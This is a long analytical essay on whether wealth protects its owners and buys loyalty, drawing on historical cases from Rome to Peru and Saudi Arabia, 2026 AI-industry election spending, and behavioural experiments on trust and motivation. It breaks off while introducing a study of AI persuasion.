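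Michele Salzman follows the senators of Rome and Italy through the next three centuries. According to the review of her book in H-Soz-Kult, they gained offices and financial rewards under Constantine after 312, and in 409, while the Gothic leader Alaric was threatening Rome, they acclaimed one of their own as emperor. They sided with the general Odoacer when he removed the last western emperor in 476. Salzman argues that senators and generals no longer needed an emperor living in Italy. Senators later had considerable influence under the Gothic king Theoderic.

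In the introduction to *The Falls of Rome*, Salzman describes how senators repeatedly used their resources to restore the city. They did so out of self-interest, since restoring buildings and competing for office brought them prestige and influence with whoever commanded the army. Their money helped protect them because they spent much of it on making themselves useful to armed men and known to the public.

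A war that they had not started finally broke Rome's senators. Justinian, the emperor in the east, sent armies to Italy in 535, and nineteen years of fighting ruined the country. His settlement of 554 then removed the financial reasons for senators to seek high office and gave more administrative work to bishops and military commanders. *The Falls of Rome* places the end of the senate in the later sixth and early seventh centuries, when Rome became a city centred on the pope and dependent on Byzantine troops.

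Soldiers did eventually displace the senators. But the senate outlived Julianus by more than 350 years, and the army that did most to destroy it came from abroad. Salzman's evidence covers families based in Rome and Italy, and senators in Britain or Africa may have done much worse. Even so, most rich families today would value wealth that kept their descendants in high office for three centuries.

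### Germany in 1933

On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, largely at the urging of the conservative politician Franz von Papen. Nazis held only three of the eleven cabinet posts, and Papen told a worried acquaintance that he and his allies had hired Hitler. Papen expected the president and the cabinet majority to control Hitler, so his mistake had little to do with money. Hitler led the largest party in parliament, and his stormtroopers outnumbered the army. In the summer of 1934 Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's associates and put Papen under house arrest.

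On 20 February 1933 about two dozen German industrialists met Hitler at Hermann Göring's official residence and pledged some 3 million Reichsmarks for the coming election. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive under democracy, and Göring added that this election would be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. The guests therefore had reason to expect that their money would help end democracy. In *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), the historian Henry Turner argued that big business had given the Nazis relatively little before Hitler took office. The pledge looks more like a payment to a man already in power than an attempt to buy control of him.

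Most of these businessmen got at least some of what they wanted, at other people's expense, and many kept their companies and profited from rearmament. The steelmaker Fritz Thyssen, an early donor, misjudged Hitler badly. He broke with the regime and fled in 1939, and it confiscated his fortune.

### Russia from 2003

In the 1990s a few Russian businessmen acquired much of the country's industry and a good deal of political influence. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, Russians widely understood that he had offered to let these businessmen keep their property if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos and then Russia's richest man, kept funding opposition parties and criticised official corruption to Putin's face.

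The police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself that October. The state presented Yukos with tax claims of more than $20 billion, and in December 2004 it sold the company's main production business for about $9.4 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft promptly bought. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. His money, foreign shareholders and excellent lawyers did not protect him from Putin, who had the prosecutors, the security services and high approval ratings. Khodorkovsky may have underestimated Putin, but he may also have accepted the risk, since he had returned to Russia after Lebedev's arrest and said he would rather go to prison than into exile.

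After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, western governments froze the assets of many Russian billionaires, partly in the hope that they would press Putin to stop. A few criticised the war, mostly cautiously. The banker Oleg Tinkov condemned it outright in April 2022 and soon sold his 35% stake in his bank. He said the Kremlin had pressured him to sell, and that he received about 3% of the stake's true value. There is no good public evidence that sanctions led any of these men to restrain the Kremlin. The sanctions took money from people who had already lost their political influence, and Putin could punish them more severely than any foreign government could.

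### The Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh

On 4 November 2017 the Saudi authorities, in a campaign led by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen on accusations of corruption. They held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, including Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, one of the richest investors in the Middle East. In January 2018 the attorney general announced that the state had summoned 381 people, many of them as witnesses, and had reached settlements worth more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion). Much of that total was in property and shares, and nobody outside the government could check it. Officials reported receiving only a small fraction of it in cash in the first year.

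The detainees paid for their freedom, so their wealth was of some use. But the crown prince set the price and could keep them locked up until they agreed to it. In the terms of the earlier models, he was a payee who had created the danger he was paid to remove.

Little public record exists of what these men thought would protect them. Many probably trusted in family rank and the old custom of sharing power among branches of the royal family. One of them, Prince Miteb, commanded an armed force, the National Guard, but the king dismissed him on the day of the arrests. The men seem to have been defeated more than to have misjudged what money could do, because it is hard to see what else the businessmen could have bought to protect themselves.

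### Technology founders in China

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also controlled the payments company Ant Group. On 24 October 2020, days before Ant was due to sell about $34 billion of shares, he gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of holding back innovation. On 3 November the authorities suspended the sale. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in January 2023 Ant announced that his share of its votes would fall from more than half to about 6%.

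The speech was almost certainly a mistake, since Ma would have lost nothing by staying silent. It suggests he overestimated how much his fame and his company's importance protected him. But regulators had worried about Ant's lending for some time and might have acted against it anyway. The Communist Party controlled the courts, the police and the press, so Ma had no way to fight back. Alibaba and its rival Tencent later each promised 100 billion yuan for social programmes that matched the party's aims. Ma lost control of Ant but remained a billionaire, with most of his fortune intact. In February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi Jinping met business leaders.

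### The fortunes that survived

These cases are famous because rich people lost, so they cannot show how often money fails to protect its owners. Many other rich people in the same countries fared better. Most Russian billionaires who stayed out of politics after 2003 kept their fortunes, at least until 2022, and Prince Alwaleed went back to running his investment company. Money and obedience together seem to have protected people fairly well under all four governments. Those who lost most had usually challenged the ruler or looked like possible rivals.

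In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people rich enough to use their wealth to defend it, and sorts them by who does the coercing. Some have armed themselves and fought one another, while others have ruled together, as the senators of republican Rome did. In what Winters calls a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler controls the means of force and protects the rich as long as it suits him. His main modern example is Suharto's Indonesia. Putin's Russia and Saudi Arabia after 2017 are close to this type.

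In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, the law protects property and the rich are unarmed. They have little reason to fear that someone will seize their companies, so they concentrate on protecting their income from taxes. Winters describes an "income defense industry" of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists who do this for them. On his account, the very rich often pay a smaller share of their income in tax than the merely prosperous, who can't afford the same advice.

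This largely answers Machiavelli for countries with stable law. A wealthy American doesn't need loyal soldiers, because the police will protect his house whatever they think of him. If he spends heavily on lawyers and little on loyalty, he has probably judged his situation correctly. He may still be neglecting the courts and public support that his lawyers depend on, since no single fortune pays for these and each rich person can leave them to the others. Lawyers can do little against a state that ignores rulings. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded about $50 billion to companies that had held most of Yukos's shares, but Russia refused to pay.

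## Records of bribes, soldiers' pay and election spending

Nobody outside the Saudi government knows what each of the men held in the Ritz-Carlton paid for his release, and most bargains between rulers and rich people are just as secret. Peru in the late 1990s is an exception, because the official who paid the bribes demanded receipts.

### A price list from Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service of Alberto Fujimori, Peru's president from 1990 to 2000. Peru had elections, opposition parties, courts and private television, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them while keeping up the appearance of a democracy. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his bribes to compare the strength of these checks on the government. Its sources include some of his receipts, transcripts of 66 recorded meetings, reports by congressional committees and testimony from insiders.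 The payments date from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori.

| Payees | Usual payment per month | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

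A television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician or a judge. The largest channel got $1.5 million, which was 100 times as much as a politician who got $15,000 and five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians together. Channel 2 signed a contract for $500,000, about 33 times the politician's $15,000. The judges' figures are the least reliable, because it is unclear how often Montesinos paid them and the total includes guesses for 26 judges.

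Montesinos couldn't sue anyone who took his money and broke a promise, so he needed other ways to enforce deals. He usually paid monthly, so anyone who cheated lost all later payments. For each payment, Channel 2 had to give him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had kept its promise. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day. His videotapes proved the other side's guilt, but using them would expose him too. He also kept telling the people he bribed that they were friends and teammates. A newspaper executive whom he paid $1 million assured him that his commitment came from friendship and had nothing to do with money.

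### Why television cost so much

Montesinos paid television owners the most, and McMillan and Zoido infer from this that television was the strongest check on the government. But the owners' wealth could also explain the high price. Under the earlier formula for the price of control, a television owner 100 times as rich as a judge would charge 100 times as much to give up something that mattered equally to both, even if the judge could do the government more harm.

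McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which was reportedly why their owners took the bribes. This is only a partial answer. Two of the channels owed one bank about $13 million, so a judge's $10,000 a month would not have helped them. The owners could also make money from their channels in other ways, and an owner who expected propaganda to drive away viewers and advertisers would want that income replaced.

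Their own explanation depends on how many people Montesinos needed. In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos could recruit those ten from 69 opposition members, so he could replace anyone who asked too much, as a leader with many possible supporters can in selectorate theory. He paid twelve members to change parties and five more to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But any channel with a large audience could hurt him if it was unbribed, even if he had bought many others, so each owner could demand a large share of what his silence was worth.

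If this is right, the price per person is a poor measure of an institution's strength. Congress might have been able to stop Montesinos if it had united, even if its members could be bought cheaply one at a time. He would probably have paid far more than $300,000 a month for his majority if he had needed to. Fear may also have kept the judges' bribes low. By 1997, 73% of the judiciary held provisional posts and could be dismissed by the government, and in the "Plata o Plomo?" model a threat reduces the bribe.

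The prices Montesinos paid show what he found hardest to buy, and probably what he feared most, but the case for television as the strongest check has to rest on a better argument, which McMillan and Zoido also make. Citizens can bring down a government only if many of them act together, and each will act only if he expects others to. A broadcast informs each viewer of an abuse and also lets him know that everyone else has seen it. Opposition politicians and honest judges need this publicity to have much effect.

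Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later told a reporter that he had turned down $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders, who later signed the contract for $500,000 a month.

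Punishing Ivcher led to protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives. Fujimori also withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it held a hearing on the case. These consequences may explain why Montesinos preferred to pay the other owners. But those owners knew what had happened to Ivcher, so they probably accepted less than they would have without the threat.

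### The broadcast

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman showed reporters a videotape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N, a cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it over and over. The channel had only tens of thousands of subscribers, but activists set up large screens in the streets. Montesinos ordered the channel owners he had bribed to play the story down, but their channels began showing the tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

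The owners had kept to the deal while the government looked secure and broke it when the government was in danger, much as the Praetorian guards abandoned Julianus. Montesinos may have left Channel N alone because he thought it too small to matter. He may also have known that he couldn't buy it, because it belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners were financially secure and cared a great deal about their reputation.

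Exposure alone doesn't explain the fall. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and Fujimori's re-election that May, which many people thought he had rigged, had already led to demonstrations. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido think it mattered that Peruvians could see the money change hands, which is harder to deny than an accusation in a newspaper.

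### Better-paid officials in Italy

Peru's senior judges took bribes worth two or three times their official salaries, which raises the question of whether higher salaries would have made them harder to bribe. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, study this question in Italian towns where criminal groups use both bribes and violence. Italian law pays mayors and other members of a town's executive 28.6% more if the last census counted more than 5,000 residents. The study compares towns just above and just below this threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. These towns should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at the threshold is probably due to pay.

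The better-paid politicians were more likely to promote openness and competition in public contracts, and they also faced more violence. The published figures, in the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), draw on 2,464 attacks on officials between 2014 and 2020. Criminals were 6.3 percentage points, or 0.28 of a standard deviation, more likely to attack members of the executive in towns just above the line. Because being attacked is a yes-or-no outcome, these figures imply that criminals attacked only about 5% of executives overall, so the increase is large.

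In the "Plata o Plomo?" model, an official's wage affects the bribe only if he might get caught, because losing a better-paid job would hurt him more. A better-paid official therefore wants a bigger bribe, which makes violence more attractive to criminals relative to bribery. The Italian evidence fits this explanation, because the change came from how politicians behaved in office, not from better candidates winning.

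According to the abstract of Pulejo and Querubín's journal version, the effects of higher pay subside after three years. The study covers small towns in one country and infers corruption from how they awarded contracts, since nobody could observe the bribes. An NGO collected the data on attacks, and it can count only those it hears about. If politicians who resist criminals also report more threats, the measured increase is too large. Despite these limits, a state that pays its inspectors well so that rich companies can't bribe them would be wise to protect them from attacks too.

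### Soldiers' pay and coups

Montesinos controlled Peru's army mainly through promotions. By 2000, 13 of the 17 most senior officers had been his classmates at the military academy. A general he had forced out said Montesinos promoted the mediocre and the weak, which is what Egorov and Sonin's model of dictators and their viziers would predict. Many other rulers use money to try to keep their soldiers content.

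The economist Gabriel Leon studied successful and failed coups in 153 countries between 1963 and 1999. Econlib (2016) reports that in the average case, raising military spending by one standard deviation lowered the probability of a coup in the following years from 18% to 8%. Leon argues that armies often stage coups to increase their funding, and supports this with his finding that military spending rises more after successful coups than after failed ones. In *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, Bove and Nisticò also find large increases after successful coups, except in some countries where the coup led to democracy.

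Comparisons of this kind are difficult because rulers who fear a coup have reason to pay their soldiers more. Suppose half of all rulers face a 20% risk of a coup and the other half a 2% risk. The rulers in danger double their soldiers' pay, which cuts their risk to 12%. The raise prevents two in five of the coups they would have faced, but a simple comparison of the two groups would still show six times as many coups where pay is high. *Does Military Spending Stabilize or Destabilize Governments?*, by Goel and Nelson, covers more than 150 countries from 2006 to 2023 and finds that higher military spending goes with more fragile states. That may be partly because governments in danger spend more on their militaries. The paper also measures fragility in general, which includes much more than coups.

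In *Grand Extortion*, Collier and Hoeffler (2006) try to separate the effect of coup risk on military spending from the effect of spending on coup risk by estimating both at once. They use neighbouring countries' military spending, which affects a country's own military budget but should not directly affect its risk of a coup. Governments respond to a higher risk by cutting military spending when the estimated yearly risk is below about 9%, and by increasing it above that level. In their model, officers in a low-risk country gain too little from threatening the government to justify the risk of a purge, but where coups are a serious danger, officers can extort money by threatening one.

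In Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide data, military spending had no significant effect on the risk of a coup, but it did in Africa, where coups were more common. Their African data cover 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. Higher spending reduced the risk of successful coups but had a weaker effect on attempts and plots. They conclude that African governments were paying protection money and that the payments worked.

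This is some evidence that rulers can buy off dangerous soldiers, but military budgets cover equipment as well as salaries, and the study can't separate the two. A ruler might also spend the money on a presidential guard to keep the regular army in check, which would be deterrence rather than buying off. Collier and Hoeffler consider this possibility but think it fits badly with the spending cuts in lower-risk countries.

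Presidential term limits were also associated with a lower risk of a coup. For a country with average characteristics, the yearly risk was 1.57% without them and 0.62% with them. Countries that adopt term limits may be more stable for other reasons, but a credible promise to leave office may give rivals less reason to seize it. Officers can have grievances besides pay. Leon thought Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 fitted his theory because military spending had fallen sharply as a share of GDP, but he also mentioned that President Erdoğan had been choosing officers for loyalty over merit.

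### AI money in the 2026 US elections

In the United States, rich people can spend as much as they like on elections through super PACs, committees that advertise for or against candidates but may not give them money. Two networks with money from the AI industry spent on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation of AI, and its donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

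*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission records, puts Leading the Future's funds at $125 million. It reports that Public First Action, the opposing committee, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Official filings are an incomplete record, though. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the $125 million is Leading the Future's own figure for its whole network, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. A linked nonprofit can pay for issue advertising without naming its donors.

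The networks did not spend everything they raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, more than $63 million. Some investors spent more separately. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. If his fortune was still about $700 billion, as Amodei estimated in January, that was less than 0.1% of it, so even this sum is weak evidence of how much he cared about the result.

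Days before the election, *The Intercept* published an analysis of the filings, which HR NEWS relays. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *The Intercept* attributes this retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives another reason, that Leading the Future thought money spent in primaries would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

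The table shows some of the contests, with figures from these reports and from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

| Contest | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | $8 million against Alex Bores by Leading the Future; $15 million for him by Public First | Bores lost |
| Illinois House seat, Democratic primary | More than $1 million for Melissa Bean by Leading the Future | Bean won |
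| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee by a Public First committee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina Senate seat | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, for the Republican Darline Graham by Leading the Future and a linked group | Graham lost |
| Montana House seat | More than $500,000 for the Republican Aaron Flint by Leading the Future | Flint lost |
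| Florida governorship | More than $2 million for the Republican Byron Donalds by Leading the Future | Donalds won |

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money worked better. In Oklahoma, for example, it backed Representative Kevin Hern, who already had Donald Trump's support and was the front-runner, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). If 48 candidates each had an 85% chance of winning without any help, about 41 would win. A group that wants members of Congress to be grateful to it has good reason to back candidates who will win anyway.

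Some money also went to candidates in trouble, which can make spending look less effective than it is. Leading the Future's allies paid for advertising for Graham in the last weeks of her campaign, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But she might have lost by more without the money, just as the rulers at risk of a coup would have faced more coups if they had paid their soldiers less. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing *WIRED*, reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. A national swing to the Democrats would have defeated some of them regardless of spending. The swing also hurt the Republicans in Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million and his side lost nearly all the statewide races.

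Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. His loss doesn't prove that the money was useless, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. Measuring the effect would require similar candidates who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their chances, as the Italian mayors did.

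Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee his support afterwards. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. Montesinos had congressmen sign a promise to take his instructions, but a super PAC has no such contract. It can threaten to fund an opponent at the next election, and if the threat works, it doesn't have to spend the money, so the threat won't appear in the filings. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises the industry, thinks Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers in this way.

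In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear these voters more than the AI industry's money.

But opponents of regulation need fewer allies than its supporters do. As Leading the Future's spokesman noted, an AI law needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block it. A group that only wants to stop a law can concentrate on the senators who are easiest to win over, much as Montesinos could choose his ten congressmen from 69.

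## Experiments on payment, loyalty and persuasion

It is hard to tell what the AI industry's election spending achieved, because donors don't choose candidates at random. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives an offer, a threat or an argument, so any difference in how people then behave is probably due to it. But experiments are less realistic, because most participants are students or paid volunteers with little to gain or lose.

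### Money for sacred things

In the formula for the price of control, more money always makes an offer more attractive. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this holds when people must give up something they regard as sacred. The study surveyed 601 Jewish settlers and 535 Palestinian refugees in the West Bank and Gaza, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

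All of them opposed the compromises in the study, and some said they would reject a compromise however much their people stood to gain. These moral absolutists, as Ginges and colleagues call them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

Each participant reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first was a bare compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. In two of the six experiments, the benefit was a life free of violence. The table shows the other four, in which it was money.

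| Participants | Compromise | Money added | Symbolic concession added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
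| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as it would in an ordinary negotiation, but increased both among absolutists. For absolutists, a symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by three-quarters. Participants were no more confident that a deal with a concession would work, so they seem to have valued the gesture for its own sake.

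This is worse for a payer than a high reservation price, which he could meet if he were rich enough. Here, offering money leaves him further from a deal than if he had not mentioned it.

Each experiment compared one sum with no money, so the results don't show whether a bigger offer would cause more anger or less. The sums were also smaller than they sound, since $1 billion a year came to about $140 for each of the roughly 7 million people in Israel at the time. Most of the money would have gone to a government, and only the $1,000 a year to participants' own families. That offer also backfired among absolutists, which is the study's best evidence that a private payment can backfire.

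The deals were imaginary, and people may say they support violence without being willing to commit it. In August 2005 Israel removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza and offered them compensation. Many stayed until soldiers led or carried them out, but few resisted with serious violence. Participants may also have used the survey to send their leaders a message.

In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people were outraged by the idea of trading a sacred value for money but gave way fairly easily when the trade-off changed, so some researchers called such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues found evidence against this among people in a real conflict, but they did not test how absolutists would respond to a very large sum they could actually collect.

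Much of the later support comes from the same researchers. Atran writes in an article for Library of Social Science (2018) that he, Ginges and Medin found that offers backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Palestinians and Israelis. *What Sustains Wars*, which draws on Atran's interviews with militants, warns that programmes to buy off would-be extremists could backfire. These studies suggest that the effect occurs in more than one conflict. A replication by researchers with no stake in the idea would be more reassuring than another study by the same team in a new country.

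A payer usually negotiates with leaders, who may be more pragmatic than their followers. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the conflict to compare them with their publics. Ginges and colleagues quote two leaders from 2006. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any talks about the right of return, and Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised a Jewish state. Both men had reason to open with such demands, but neither asked for money. A government negotiating with an owner who sees his company as a moral mission might also get further with an apology or public recognition than with a larger payment.

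### Control and trust

The men in Rushkoff's story considered controlling their guards with collars and locks. Falk and Kosfeld (2004) studied a much milder form of control in *Distrust*, an early version of *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In each pair of students in Zurich, one student, the agent, received 120 points worth real money and could transfer any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double the amount transferred. Before the transfer, the principal could require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. A purely selfish agent gives only what he must, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set the minimum.

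Most principals did not set the minimum, and on average they were right. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 if the principal left them free and about 12 if he did not. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 and 17.5. At 20 points there was little difference, because the extra points that selfish agents were forced to give nearly made up for what offended agents held back. In this game, control did less damage as it got heavier. That is somewhat reassuring for an employer considering collars for his guards, but he can't write down everything he needs from a guard as a minimum.

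The effect was weaker when the experiment was repeated. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated it three times with the two lower minimums and 364 people. In the final version, published in 2012 with a larger sample, some agents still gave less when the principal controlled them, but the reduction was usually too small to make control a mistake.

A modest difference between groups of people could account for this. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe control aversion as a loss of motivation that some agents experience when they face enforcement. Suppose resentful agents would give 30 points freely but only 10 under a minimum of 10, while selfish agents would give nothing freely and 10 under the minimum. If 40% are resentful, trust brings in an average of 12 points and control brings in 10. If 30% are resentful, trust brings in only 9, while control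 still brings in 10. An employer would need to know which group his staff resemble, and he can't find out without risking trusting them.

Students may be a poor guide to how people who run companies behave. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) compared students with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry in a trust game. One player sent money to another, the experimenter increased the amount, and the second player decided how much to return. In one version, the first player could also threaten a penalty for returning too little.

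The executives trusted their partners considerably more than the students did and were also more trustworthy, so together they earned more. In both groups, threatening a penalty made partners less trustworthy. Partners in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* were most trustworthy when the other player could have threatened a penalty but chose not to, presumably because this showed trust. Players who made the threat may also have differed in other ways, such as asking for more money back, which could explain part of the gap.

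Most of the executives and most of the students used the threat anyway, so they seem to have undervalued trust and done worse as a result. But most of Falk and Kosfeld's principals chose not to control their agents and did better for it, so the two games give conflicting evidence on whether people generally rely too much on control. The executives also used the threat significantly less often than the students, which is the opposite of what we would expect if running a company made people put too much faith in penalties. However, they were dealing with other executives, and they might trust hired guards less.

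### What people think moves others

The claim that the rich underestimate loyalty is partly a claim that they think other people care more about money, and less about everything else, than those people really do. Psychologists have directly tested whether people make this mistake, though mostly with participants of ordinary means.

In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In one study, students thought that a $15 payment would nearly double the number of their peers willing to give blood. When students were asked about themselves, the payment raised the share who said they would give by only about ten percentage points. In another study, people overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about restrictions on smoking.

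Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated both studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, after registering their plans. Participants substantially overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by 0.59 standard deviations in the American sample and 0.57 in the British one. For smoking, the overestimates were 0.75 and 0.84. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, lists this as the only replication and classes it as successful.

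Both papers compare guesses with what people say they would do. If people exaggerate their willingness to give blood without pay, the guesses may be closer to actual donation rates than they appear.

In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, Heath (1999) studied the same kind of mistake in the workplace. He asked 74 business students in Chicago, with an average of nearly six years' work experience, to rank eight reasons for working. Four were external rewards (pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager), and four were internal, such as learning new things and doing something worthwhile. The students also predicted how their classmates, managers at Citibank and the bank's telephone staff would rank them. They could win $10 for accurate predictions, and Heath told them their classmates would see their results.

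Only 22% of the students put an external reward first for themselves, but 54% predicted that the managers would, and 85% predicted that the telephone staff would. The students expected pay to rank first on average in both groups, but both groups ranked it seventh out of eight, well below developing their skills and doing something worthwhile. About half the students expected to win the $10, but only 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else was like them, 62% would have won.

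In two further studies, Heath checked whether the students were merely flattering themselves. They did sometimes think other people had less admirable motives than their own, but even after he allowed for that, they overestimated how much external rewards mattered to others. In one of these studies, 94 students chose how to describe a $1,000 bonus. They thought a typical employee would respond best to hearing what the money could buy, rather than that the company valued him. Students made a larger error about a classmate when they disliked that classmate's job, perhaps because they couldn't imagine anyone doing it for pleasure.

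In Heath's last study, 25 managers and 29 telephone staff at Citibank judged what motivated people they worked with every day. Despite this familiarity, managers still overestimated how much external rewards mattered to their staff, even to employees they had picked out as caring about the work itself. Staff thought such rewards mattered more to a friend on their team than to themselves, but assumed that their managers' motives were much like their own.

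### Whether the wealthy make this mistake

The people making predictions in these studies were students, bank employees and online volunteers. None of the studies tested very wealthy people, so using them as evidence about billionaires means assuming that billionaires are like everyone else, which is a reasonable starting point. Some of Heath's business students were managers, and managerial experience made no difference to the size of their error.

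But these studies do not support the stronger claim that wealth makes people blind to loyalty. A very rich man might be worse than other people at judging motives, because so many of those he meets want his money, or better, because he has the money to learn from experience which of his staff would have stayed for less. Fehr and List's executives, the participants closest to wealthy elites, were more trusting than the students.

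A mistake about what guards want is less dangerous to the rich if their rivals make it too. Suppose a tycoon and his rival both believe that guards care only about pay. The tycoon overpays his guards to prevent defection, and the rival offers them money when he might have offered them respect. Both waste money, but the tycoon may keep his guards. He is in serious danger only from someone who understands the guards better than he does, as Severus may have understood the soldiers who had admired Pertinax.

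The motives Heath measured are also not the same as loyalty. An employee who loves learning new things isn't working only for the money, but he isn't loyal if he would readily leave for more interesting work. Heath's results therefore suggest that employers neglect inexpensive ways of keeping people, such as better jobs and some recognition. Rankings of reasons for working can't show whether employers also overlook people who would stand by them against their own interests.

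### How well AI persuades

A rich person who wants public support needs to change the minds of people he will never employ. For most of history this required human persuaders, and the best were scarce. Early AI systems were no better than people at persuasion on average, and a debating system built in 2021 could not match professional debaters. By 2025 some chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary online workers, or more so.

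*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. It first appeared in June 2026 under a broader title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI system, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

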